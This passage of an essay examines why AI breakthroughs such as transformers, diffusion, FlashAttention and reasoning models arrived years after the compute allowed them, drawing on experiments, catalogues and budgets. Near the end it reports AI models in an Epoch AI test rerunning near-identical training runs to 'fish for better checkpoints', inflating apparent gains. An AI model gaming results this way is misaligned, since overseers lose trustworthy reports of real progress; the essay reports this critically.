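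Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues examined the difference more closely in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025). They trained two base models with 3 billion weights each, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similar low scores and were trained the same way, using TinyZero, a small public replication of R1-Zero. After 250 steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

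Qwen already tended to check its results and abandon approaches that failed, while Llama rarely did either. To test whether this caused the difference, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on a few examples of such behaviour before the reinforcement learning, and it then matched Qwen. Examples that reached the wrong answer worked just as well. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless tokens did not help, so length alone does not explain the improvement.

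They got the same result by training Llama on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text selected for these behaviours. A control set of equal size without the behaviours brought little improvement. The extra training took roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about what one 2015 GPU could do in a day, yet it produced a result that Meta's much larger training run had not. This comparison understates the compute needed, since a Qwen model with 32 billion weights chose and rewrote the text. Countdown is also a narrow test, and other tasks may depend on other behaviours.

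Once a suitable base model exists, the reinforcement learning can take very little compute. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a run of 11 hours and 16 minutes on a model with 1.5 billion weights. The trained model solved 80% of a set of problems from the AMC, an easier contest that leads to the AIME.

### New abilities or old ones?

The experiments with Countdown suggest that reinforcement learning strengthens habits that a model already has. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, went further and argued that this training adds no new reasoning ability. They gave base models and their trained versions many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models solved more problems when only one attempt was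 counted, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark with tens or hundreds of attempts.

A hypothetical example with two problems shows how this can happen. The base model solves each problem in 1% of attempts, while the trained model solves the first in 80% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts allowed | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 40% |
| 256 | 92% | 50% |

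Reinforcement learning can make a model more accurate on a single attempt while reducing the range of problems it can solve over many attempts. Yue and colleagues found that on one set of training problems, accuracy with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved within 256 attempts fell. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The base models also gave high probability to the trained models' answers, so they could have produced those answers without the extra training.

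Some of the correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read the working for the hardest problems that each model solved. On AIME, they found valid working for five of the six clear cases from the base model and four of the six from the trained one. The samples are small, but the base model's successes were not all luck. The comparison on programming problems is more reliable, since a guess will hardly ever pass a full set of tests.

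The conclusion may not hold for longer training. One of the programming models had been trained for 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model given more reinforcement learning would overtake the base model. They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, does extend the range of problems the model can solve.

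*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts the finding for standard training and explains it by the empty groups described above. When problems are just beyond a model's reach, no attempt succeeds, so there is nothing to reinforce. The paper proposes a curriculum that first gives the model some outside structure, and argues that this does extend the model's reach. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that rewards are scarcest when the subject or style of reasoning is new to the model.

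This dispute matters much more for what the method can eventually do than for when it could have started. Both sides agree that the standard version needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek similarly write that V3-Base's training text contained a lot of reasoning, which let the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

### Could it have come in 2022?

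By 2022, the largest companies probably had base models good enough to start this kind of training. In June of that year, Google's Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on mathematical text, solved about a third of a standard set of competition problems. At that success rate, many groups of 16 answers would contain both right and wrong ones. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and was already using reinforcement learning to make its models follow instructions.

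Repeating the R1-Zero run on PaLM, though, would have taken around 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than half the compute used to train PaLM itself. PaLM used all 540 billion of its weights for every token, about 15 times as many as V3 uses. A company could have justified that much compute for a method it trusted, but hardly for an untested one. A first test with shorter answers and fewer training steps would have needed less compute, but might have missed the effect.

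Several ordinary choices could hide the benefit of reinforcement learning. DeepSeekMath capped answers at 1,024 tokens, while R1-Zero could write 32,768, and its accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled that limit late in training. PPO, the older algorithm that most researchers would have tried first, did much worse than GRPO when one setting was left at the default used in most public programs. It did nearly as well once DeepSeek tuned that setting. Researchers also usually began by fine-tuning on human solutions, which often leave out the checking and backtracking that a model needs to learn.

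Researchers also had reasonable alternatives to rewarding only the final answer, which looks almost too crude by comparison. They could reward each step of the working separately, or search through a tree of partial solutions, as Go programs do. DeepSeek tried both and abandoned them, the first because single steps were hard to judge and the model could cheat, and the second because text offers far more possible continuations than a board game.

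Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, so the 3-billion-parameter version that did well at Countdown took about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly as much as GPT-3 in 2020. There was therefore enough compute to train it in 2020, but it was trained on about sixty times as much text as GPT-3, and Alibaba used larger models to filter that text and write some of it. The web pages used to train V3 also contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The training data of 2024 was therefore partly a product of earlier compute, which a FLOP count for the final model doesn't include.

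Base-model quality explains nearly all of the thirty years between REINFORCE and STaR. It also explains most of the wait for researchers outside the largest companies, who had no strong open models to start from until about 2024. DeepSeek had the algorithm in February of that year, and it released R1 only a month after its strongest base model. For OpenAI and Google, the need for a training recipe seems to explain the two years after 2022 better, although OpenAI has not said how much of that time it spent developing o1. Other companies had reasoning models within months of o1's release, so by then they must have had adequate base models and lacked mainly the evidence that such a simple reward would work.

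## Tests of which methods would have worked with less compute

Dividing a method's FLOP by the speed of an old machine gives an estimate of when somebody could have run it, but not whether it would have beaten its rivals on that machine or whether anyone could have discovered it using that machine. Four projects provide some measurements. Barnett added up the compute behind 36 published techniques, and Sanderson and colleagues trained small language models with and without particular methods. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a neural network from 1989 and added modern improvements, and a hobbyist trained a transformer on a 1970s minicomputer.

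### The compute behind 36 techniques

Barnett's catalogue bears on the claim that discovering a method takes more compute than people had. It covers techniques that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. For each technique, it totals the compute used to train every model for the paper that introduced it, including the ablations. The total for the transformer paper is 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about two thirds of it for the two main models. Eight GPUs from 2010 could have run all of those experiments in four months.

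Nine of the 36 techniques took negligible FLOP. Eight of these are faster ways to compute the same result, so testing them didn't require training a whole model to check that it still learned. But five of the nine ran on hardware faster than eight NVIDIA H100s, and one, a scheme for splitting a model across many chips, ran on machines with the combined speed of about 300,000 GPUs from 2010. For the other 27 techniques, the compute used in the papers grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Compute per dollar grew by a factor of only 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more.

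Barnett then asked how many techniques would have been possible if nobody could use more compute than it took to train GPT-2, about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. AlphaFold 2's final run used a similar amount. Roughly half the techniques fit under this cap (21 of the 36, by the catalogue's figures).

Of the 28 techniques published before 2024, 21 fit under the cap, but none of the eight published in 2024 do. Perhaps the easy ideas had run out and the remaining ones needed bigger experiments, or perhaps researchers in 2024 used more compute because they had it. The experiments in the FlashAttention paper clearly used more than necessary. They took 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP because Dao and colleagues trained whole models, but a few milliseconds on one chip are enough to see that FlashAttention is faster.

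The main objection is that these compute totals leave out failed experiments and earlier research. The transformer's total excludes the team's unpublished variants and the work that produced attention, Adam and residual connections. Barnett replies that researchers with a tight limit on compute would have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner.

Nobody knows which error is larger, but it is easy to check how much either would matter. This table changes the compute for the 27 techniques by a fixed factor and assumes that the other nine stay negligible:

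| Compute needed, relative to the published experiments | Techniques under the GPT-2 cap |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 25 of 36 |
| The same | 21 |
| 10 times | 15 |
| 100 times | 12 |

If developing each technique took a hundred times the published compute, the transformer would no longer fit within the limit. Twelve techniques still would: the nine that needed negligible compute, byte-pair encoding, AdamW, and Rabe and Staats's memory-saving attention. Barnett's result is therefore well supported for engineering improvements. For larger ideas, it depends on how many failed attempts came before the successful one, which the papers don't report.

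Fitting under the cap also doesn't mean that a technique could have come much earlier, because many of these techniques fix problems that only arise when training large transformers. The catalogue contains only techniques that ended up in a leading open model, so it can't include good ideas that nobody followed up.

### Gains on two small models

Sanderson and colleagues tested the payoff version, in which a method works on a small machine but isn't worth using there. They call a method compute-independent if it gives similar gains at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps little or even does harm at low compute but helps a lot at high compute. From published results, they classed the transformer, sparse attention, multi-query attention and mixture of experts as compute-dependent, and layer normalisation, FlashAttention and rotary position embedding as compute-independent.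 Sparse attention compares each word with only some of the earlier ones, and a mixture of experts processes each word with a few of its many sub-networks. Rotary embedding marks word order by rotating the queries and keys, so that their match depends on how far apart two words are.

They then trained scaled-down versions of GPT-2 with about 50 and 110 million weights, adding one method at a time. Every run lasted 50,000 steps. They calculated the gain by dividing the number of steps the baseline took to reach its final loss by the number the modified model took to reach that loss. If the modified model never reached it, they compared the steps each model needed to reach the modified model's best loss. They left out mixture of experts, which didn't suit models this small.

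| Method added | Gain, 50 million weights | Gain, 110 million weights | Lowest loss, 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.542 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 | 3.418 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 | 3.535 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 | 3.532 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 | 3.498 |
| Rotary position embedding | 1.87 | 1.35 | 3.398 |
| The last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 | 3.287 |

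The combined gain of about 3.5 shows that some improvements help even very small models. The baseline was weak, though, because it lacked layer normalisation, which the original transformer already had. The three methods' separate gains multiply to 3.65, so together they do slightly worse than they would if they were independent, although Sanderson and colleagues suggest that they reinforce one another.

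Sparse attention and multi-query attention hurt the smaller model and were roughly neutral in the larger one, as the classification predicts. But the gains from layer normalisation and rotary embedding were smaller in the larger model, which the classification doesn't predict. With only two sizes, about a factor of two apart, neither trend is well established. The runs were also short, whereas a full-size model of this kind needs about 600,000 steps to finish learning. FlashAttention computes the same function as ordinary attention, so its gain should be exactly 1, and any departure from 1 gives some idea of the noise.

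The results for the larger model are also inconsistent. By the study's definition, a model that gets below the baseline's final loss must have a gain of at least 1. Sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, well below the baseline's and also below layer normalisation's, but its published gain is 0.96, so one of these numbers must be wrong. If the loss is right, sparse attention went from the worst change in the smaller model to one of the best in the larger one, which would be much stronger evidence of compute dependence than the published gain.

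The classification could also reflect what researchers were looking for. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found that the largest gains grow with compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that this pattern may have arisen because growing compute gave researchers a reason to look for methods that do well at large scale, and the means to test them. With a fixed supply of compute, they might have found methods that make better use of small training runs. If so, we can't tell from the record whether good small-scale methods are rare or just neglected.

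### Multi-query attention

Multi-query attention is the best example for testing compute dependence, because the original experiments were small and measured its main benefit directly. For each new word a transformer writes, the chip has to fetch the keys and values of all the earlier words, and every attention head has its own set. *Fast Transformer Decoding* (Shazeer, 2019) proposed that the heads keep separate queries but share one set of keys and values. With eight heads, and 128 numbers in each key and each value, every layer stores 256 numbers per word instead of 2,048.

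Shazeer first worked out the benefit on paper. The amount of data moved per arithmetic operation during generation is roughly proportional to

n/d + 1/b

where n is the length of the text, d is the width of the model and b is the number of texts that the chip generates at once. A larger b reduces the second term. Sharing keys and values divides the first term by the number of heads. If the text is as long as the model is wide, that term falls from 1 to 1/8.

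The experiment used a translation model with 211 million weights. Sharing cut the decoder's time per word fragment from 46 microseconds to 3.8. Training took about the same time, and quality on the development set was slightly lower (a BLEU score of 26.5, against 26.7). Each model trained for about two hours on 32 TPU v3 cores, using roughly 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Eight GPUs from 2010 could have done that much computation in about two weeks.

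Sanderson and colleagues know about this speedup but still class the method as compute-dependent, partly because fetching keys and values becomes a more serious bottleneck in larger models with longer texts. Their experiment measured only how quickly the loss on held-out text fell during training, which multi-query attention was not designed to improve. Josephson, a member of the team, concluded more broadly in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

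A commenter on the forum copy of the essay, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, replied that this is false for the study's main examples. The final runs in the papers on the transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention all used around 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the first successful experiments were probably 5 to 100 times smaller. Researchers can still discover a method whose gain grows with scale if they can predict that growth from small runs.

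Josephson had answered a similar point from the researcher Tom Davidson by noting that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. That may well be true of work in 2025, but people didn't find these three methods that way. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was also visible in the small models that Gundlach and colleagues trained. The commenter is right about the history, but admits that today's undiscovered methods may not be as predictable.

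Multi-query attention spread slowly anyway, probably because few people in 2019 were generating enough text to care about the cost. Some also disliked the loss of quality. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) offered a compromise in which small groups of heads share keys and values. The method comes close to ordinary attention in quality and to multi-query attention in speed, and Llama 3 uses it. The paper also showed how to convert an existing model with 5% of its original training compute.

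### A digit recogniser from 1989

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. It had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 images of 16 × 16 pixels. Training took three days on a Sun workstation. In 2022 Karpathy rebuilt the network and asked how much later ideas could have improved it. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to the same size. His version trained in 90 seconds on a laptop.

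Karpathy then added modern methods one at a time, keeping each change as he went on to the next:

| Change | Passes through the data | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Original result from 1989 | 23 | 5.00% |
| Rebuilt network | 23 | 4.09% |
| Cross-entropy loss | 23 | 4.38% |
| AdamW optimiser | 23 | 3.59% |
| Shifting images by up to one pixel | 60 | 2.19% |
| Dropout and rectified units | 80 | 1.59% |

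Cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, is based on the probability the network gives to the right answer. With it, the network memorised the training set perfectly but did no better on new digits. Shifting the images made memorisation harder, as did dropout, which here switched off a random quarter of the inputs to the largest layer at each training step. Rectified units made little difference when Karpathy tried them alone.

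The first two changes are too small to mean much. The test set had 2,007 digits, so a 4% error rate is about 80 mistakes, and chance alone would move that count by about nine. The overall drop from 82 mistakes to 32 is far larger than that.

These improvements would have raised the training time in 1989 from three days to almost twelve. Adding data was less efficient. With 50,000 training images, the error fell to 2.74% without the new methods and to 1.25% with all of them. But Karpathy trained the unimproved network on the larger set for 100 passes, which took 30 times as much computation as the original run and would have taken the 1989 workstation three months. Somebody would also have had to label the extra images.

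Better methods would therefore have improved results on this task with the hardware of the time. Dropout, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2012, is a particularly clear example because it requires almost no extra arithmetic per step and would have helped a network that a workstation could train in 1989.

Other modern ideas would not have helped. Karpathy tried a miniature vision transformer with about the same number of weights and operations as the 1989 design, but couldn't match its performance. He left out residual connections and normalisation because they matter mainly in much larger networks. After a few more attempts, he ran out of improvements and concluded that going further in 1989 would have required a bigger computer. The payoff version of the claim therefore holds for only some methods, even on a single task.

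The reconstruction provides much less evidence about whether researchers could have discovered these methods in 1989. Karpathy knew in advance which ideas had succeeded, and he could test one in a minute and a half. Trying a hundred variants of the original network would have taken him two and a half hours, compared with ten months on one workstation in 1989.

### A transformer on a 1970s minicomputer

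The remaining project tests only whether an old machine could run the method at all. In *ATTN/11*, from March 2026, the programmer dbrll trained a transformer on a PDP-11/34A, a minicomputer from the late 1970s, to reverse a sequence of eight digits. Tom's Hardware's *Veteran Windows dev shows off AI running on 47-year-old PDP11* gives the programmer's name as Damien Boureille.

The model has one layer and one attention head, and represents each digit by 16 numbers. It has 1,216 weights: 160 for the ten digits, 128 for the eight positions, 768 for the queries, keys and values, and 160 for the output. Boureille kept the residual connection but left out layer normalisation, which a single layer doesn't need. The model also has no decoder and lacks the small network that normally processes each word after attention. Attention alone is enough to reverse digits, since that only requires moving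 them.

The first version, written in Fortran, would have taken an estimated 6.5 hours to train. It needed 1,500 steps and used the same learning rate (step size) for every weight. Using a rate of 0.08 for the attention weights and 0.0025 for the output weights cut training to 600 steps and about 2.5 hours. The Adam optimizer sets such rates automatically, but it would have tripled the memory needed for the weights, so Boureille tuned the rates by hand.

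The largest speedup came from rewriting the program in assembly language, which controls the processor directly, and replacing floating-point numbers with scaled integers. A table of 256 stored values replaced the exponential in the softmax. Each training step then took about one second instead of fifteen, and the model reached 100% accuracy after 350 steps, or 5.5 minutes. It also got all ten test sequences right. Dave Plummer, a retired Windows developer, repeated the run on a faster PDP-11/44 in about 3.5 minutes, according to Tom's Hardware.

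So the transformer's central operation doesn't need a modern chip. But Boureille used the minicomputer only for the final run. He first checked the arithmetic on a modern computer, in a language that traces every intermediate value, and had help from AI tools. He also knew the design would work. In the 1970s, few people even knew how to train a network with more than one layer of adjustable weights.

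Few people at the time would probably have wanted the result either, because an ordinary program can easily reverse a list, as Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* points out. Reversing digits is a good test of attention because the network has to move each digit according to its position alone, and Google included the task in its software for the original transformer. But someone who built this model in 1978 would have had a slower and less reliable way to reverse digits, and no evidence that the same design could translate a sentence.

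Getting that evidence takes much more computation. If each training step used one sequence, the whole run took roughly 2 × 10⁷ operations. The published training compute for the smaller of the two 2017 transformers is about 160 billion times as large. The smallest runs in which transformers and LSTMs have been compared on real text took around 10¹⁶ FLOP each. A four-processor Cray X-MP, one of the fastest computers of 1984, had a peak speed of about 8 × 10⁸ FLOP/s. At 30% of that speed, one such run would have taken sixteen months and produced a poor language model.

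## What made the insights late

Of the seven main cases, five came at least five years after a well-funded group could have paid for the compute.

| Case | Feasible | Demonstrated | Lag | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual connections | 2005 (digits), 2010 (photographs) | 2015 | 5 to 10 years | Little interest in deep networks before 2012 |
| Transformer | 2010 | 2017 | 7 years | Missing companion methods |
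| Diffusion models | 2010 | 2020 | 10 years, 5 of them after publication | Attention on rival methods, and two groups of researchers unaware of each other |
| AlphaFold 2 | 2016 | 2020 | 4 years | Cost of trial and error |
| FlashAttention | 2017 | 2022 | 5 years | Few people with both of the necessary skills |
| Muon | 2015 | 2024 | 9 years | Real gains hard to tell from badly tuned comparisons |
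| Reasoning models | 2022 | 2024 | 2 years | Search for a training recipe |

FlashAttention's feasibility date is the year the transformer was introduced, since it had nothing to speed up before then. Muon's is the year orthogonalised gradients were first published. The last column is a judgement, because most of the delays had more than one cause.

AlphaFold 2 and reasoning models needed the most compute and had the shortest lags. This is partly because a method that takes 10²⁴ FLOP became feasible only recently, so it can't be very late yet, whereas one that takes 10¹⁸ FLOP can easily be a decade late. The table therefore doesn't show that researchers find compute-intensive methods faster.

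### Missing parts and hidden problems

Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* describes a map of more than 1,550 technologies, each descended from earlier ones or from something in nature. If a breakthrough was late because a component was missing, it should have come soon after the last component did. The transformer fits this pattern, since it came about a year after layer normalisation and byte-pair encoding, and so does AlphaFold 2. But diffusion came nearly three years after its last component, FlashAttention four years after the running softmax, and Muon six years after Shampoo.

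The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. If a field produces new components every year and designers like to use the latest ones, every new system will contain a recent part, whether or not the part is needed. A better test is to remove the part and see whether the method still works. Residual networks, for instance, can train without batch normalisation. Adam's importance to the transformer is less clear. Gundlach and colleagues could hardly scale up a transformer with large batches without Adam, but in their small models the choice of optimiser made less than a twofold difference.

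A problem can also stay hidden until somebody fixes another one. The solution should then follow within a year or two, as residual connections did after better initialisation and batch normalisation in 2015. FlashAttention fits this pattern loosely, because slow memory became a serious obstacle only as chips got much faster at arithmetic. Diffusion doesn't fit, because the photographs it generated in 2015 were obviously poor.

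### Was it the data?

The scientist and entrepreneur Alexander Wissner-Gross proposed in 2016 that the real limit on AI breakthroughs was data. His essay, Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, dates the main algorithm and the main dataset behind six famous advances:

| Advance | Year | Age of the algorithm | Age of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
| Deep Blue's chess victory | 1997 | 14 | 6 |
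| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| Watson's win on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet's image classification | 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player | 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | | 18.2 | 2.7 |

Wissner-Gross suggested that old papers may already contain the algorithms for future breakthroughs, and that building better datasets might speed up progress about tenfold.

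Six successes chosen by one person can't establish this. The essay leaves out datasets that led to nothing, and it dates algorithms and data differently. GoogLeNet used a variant of a 25-year-old design, and the essay dates the algorithm from the original. For Watson, it dates the text collection from its latest update, although Wikipedia had been online for ten years. Eighteen years is also long enough for hardware to explain the wait, since chips that double in speed every two and a half years become about 150 times faster in that time.

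The later cases show how much the choice of dates matters:

| Case | Age of the data | Age of the nearest earlier method | Age of an early relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual connections | 6 years (CIFAR-10) | under 1 (highway network) | 18 (LSTM) |
| Transformer | 8 (French–English text) | 3 (attention in translation) | 26 (fast weights) |
| Diffusion models | 11 (CIFAR-10) | 5 (the 2015 version) | 15 (score matching) |
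| AlphaFold 2 | 12 (50,000 protein structures) | 2 (AlphaFold 1) | 33 (positions that mutate together) |
| Average | 9 | under 3 | 23 |

The breakthroughs came 23 years after early relatives of their algorithms, which resembles Wissner-Gross's result, but less than three years after the nearest earlier method. The data were about nine years old on average, so a lack of data probably didn't cause most of these delays. AlphaFold 2 is a partial exception, because some of its collections of protein sequences dated only from 2017 or later. A lack of data better explains the delay in reasoning models. Their training rule was 32 years old, but their base models learned from text that developers had only recently collected and filtered.

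The AI researcher Jack Morris makes a newer version of the argument in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*. Each big advance, he says, opened up a new source of data. Deep image networks used ImageNet, transformers used the text of the web, chatbots used human ratings, and reasoning models used programs that check answers. Without the transformer, some other design might have learned from the same text. He cites a project in which researchers spent about a year adjusting a different design until it matched a transformer trained on the same data.

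That experiment suggests that several designs can work once people know what to aim for, but it doesn't show that data were scarce. Google's 2005 translation system used more than 1.8 trillion words and other tokens from the web and news pages, twelve years before the transformer. Calculators and compilers, which Morris gives as examples of answer-checkers, are even older. In both cases the data source existed first, but researchers lacked a method that could make good use of it.

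### The right kind of hardware

A FLOP count doesn't distinguish between kinds of computer. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Its main example is neural networks. Most of the necessary algorithms had been published by 1989, but ordinary processors were bad at the large matrix multiplications that networks need, because all their data had to pass through one channel to memory. Designers of specialized AI computers in the 1980s built them mostly for logic programs.

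Companies developed GPUs for graphics, but the chips also happened to suit neural networks, and researchers began using them to run these networks in the 2000s. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Hooker's explanation accounts for the slow progress before 2010 better than it accounts for the delays in the table, because nearly all of those delays start in 2010 or later, when GPUs were already the right kind of machine. Hooker also goes too far in writing that training networks with multiple layers on ordinary processors "simply wasn't possible", since LeCun's team trained their digit recogniser that way in 1989.

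Hardware may still have determined which idea won. The transformer uses a GPU far more fully than a classical LSTM does, and xLSTM caught up only after its designers found a form that trains in parallel. Hooker suggests that capsule networks may have lost out because of hardware. They were designed to handle rotation and the arrangement of parts better than ordinary image networks, and they ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. Nobody knows whether they would have become important on different chips, and Hooker accepts that such counterfactuals are hard to test.

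*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips tuned for transformers could now hold back text diffusion, which writes by removing noise from text. But *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out, in response to Hooker, that researchers can also influence chip design by writing software for a new kind of chip before it is widely available, which helps create a market for it. This influence is slow because a new chip typically takes two to three years to develop and costs $30–80 million, by Hooker's figures.

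Software matters in the same way. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers used LISP and Prolog, which suited logic but made neural networks awkward to program. Researchers also used to work out the derivatives of each new design by hand and write code for them. Later, automatic differentiation libraries such as Theano (from about 2010), TensorFlow (2015) and PyTorch (2017) did this for them. These libraries record the operations in a program and apply the chain rule backwards through them, so trying a new design may take only a few extra lines of code. This saves researchers time, which FLOP counts don't measure.

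AlphaFold 2 probably benefited most from libraries that compute derivatives automatically. Its structure module updates positions in space over eight rounds, and differentiating that by hand would have been slow and error-prone. Residual connections had little need for the libraries, since the derivative of the added path is 1. A lack of libraries doesn't explain the slow progress of diffusion either, because Sohl-Dickstein's 2015 code already used one, Theano. The libraries were an obstacle to FlashAttention because they hid how data moved between levels of GPU memory.

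### Separate communities and fashion

If the delay came from researchers not reading each other's work, the pieces should already have been in print, and progress should have been quick once somebody combined them. Diffusion fits this explanation well, since Ho's result came about a year after Song and Ermon's paper. FlashAttention also fits, because it needed both transformer research and low-level chip programming. According to Hooker, these fields drifted apart because processors improved so predictably that machine learning researchers came to treat hardware as something to work around.

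The explanation fails for the transformer, because Uszkoreit had already worked on attention without recurrence and was on the team that built the final design. It also fails for residual connections, because a co-inventor of the LSTM was on the highway network team.

Fashion is harder to test because it could explain almost any delay. One way to check is to look for failed attempts, which should be rarer for an idea people ignored than for one that was difficult. Few researchers seem to have tried to improve diffusion between 2015 and 2019, which suggests neglect. Fashion is a poor explanation for Muon's delay, because optimisers had plenty of attention and Tuddenham and colleagues came close to Muon in 2022. The test isn't very reliable, though, because most failed experiments never get published.

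Fashion also overlaps with the other causes. Symbolic AI, which relied on hand-written rules, was popular partly because the programming languages of the time suited it. Researchers who preferred adversarial networks to diffusion were choosing the method that made the best images at the time.

### Benefits that appear only at scale

If an idea came late because small experiments couldn't show its value, its early results should be poor and should improve with a larger model. Reasoning models fit this pattern, since STaR's training loop failed with GPT-2.

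The rules for choosing a model's size are another example. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published rules for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers should increase both equally, a result known as Chinchilla, after their model. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the two sets of rules are about equally efficient at the scales Kaplan tested but diverge at larger ones. A developer with a small budget would therefore have lost little by using Kaplan's rules.

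Finding the mistake still did not strictly require large-scale experiments. Later researchers traced it partly to the small size of the models, and partly to leaving out the weights that represent words and to a badly chosen training setting. More careful small experiments might have caught the last two problems.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they can account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the Chinchilla correction. Both help more as compute grows, but the transformer was already ahead of the LSTM in small models, so its benefit was visible there. Lack of scale is an even weaker explanation for Muon's late arrival, since its advantage shrank with scale in some experiments.

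### What compute buys

Having enough compute for the final training run is of little use to a group that lacks the compute for the experiments needed to find the method. On this view, compute matters mainly because it lets researchers run more experiments.

At Jumper's rate of one success in ten attempts, a project that needs ten successful ideas takes about a hundred experiments. If each experiment depends on the result of the last and takes 12 hours, as training the smaller transformer did in 2017, the project takes 50 days. On eight GPUs from 2010, each experiment would take three days and the project would take 300 days.

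AI companies' budgets suggest that exploration is expensive. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies:

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

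The Chinese companies' totals come from their stock market filings. Epoch AI derived OpenAI's total from press reports that it spent $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute. The $1 billion was only part of the research cost, which was spread over several years. Epoch assumed two years, which makes $2 billion for research and $5 billion in all. The reports were based on investor documents from September 2024, so part of the year's spending was projected.

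The other 90% of OpenAI's spending covered experiments, but also making synthetic data and training models that OpenAI never released. These are shares of money rather than FLOP, and chips often sit idle between experiments, so the imbalance in computation is probably smaller. The shares also don't show how much any one idea cost, because the same $5 billion paid for work on many methods.

The compute used for exploration can grow even when the compute for the final training run doesn't. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, though GPT-5's final training run used less.

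If exploration is the main cost, companies that copy the leaders should be able to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to test it.

Among the historical cases, the need for trial and error best explains AlphaFold 2's delay, and it probably explains some of the transformer's. It doesn't explain why residual connections or Muon came late, because researchers could test both with very little compute.

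### Can money buy an unseen idea?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test by the research group Epoch AI. Two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. They had no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO).

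*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO as an improvement on methods such as GRPO, which give a model only a reward for each answer. With SDPO, the model also receives feedback on its attempt, such as an error message from a failed test, and uses it to recalculate the probability of each word in the attempt. Training then moves the probabilities the model gives without feedback towards the revised ones, so it learns which parts of the answer to change.

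On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but its method made training much slower and seemed to be copied from earlier work. The figure fell to 15% after Epoch adjusted for training time and left out gains from repeated runs. Fable 5's figure was 2% in the full report (Owen, 2026), which the summary describes as no improvement.

A shortage of compute is an unlikely explanation. If the GPUs were H100s running at 10% of peak speed, each model had about 10²¹ FLOP, more than 25 times the total for the experiments in the transformer paper. The models also used some of this compute badly, repeating nearly identical runs and keeping the best results, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The best of ten such runs will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a useless change can look like progress.

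Knowing the answer wasn't enough to fully solve the task. Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to build it, got several bad results and gave up. A researcher who thought of the transformer in 2010 could have made the same mistake and given up after a few failed runs.

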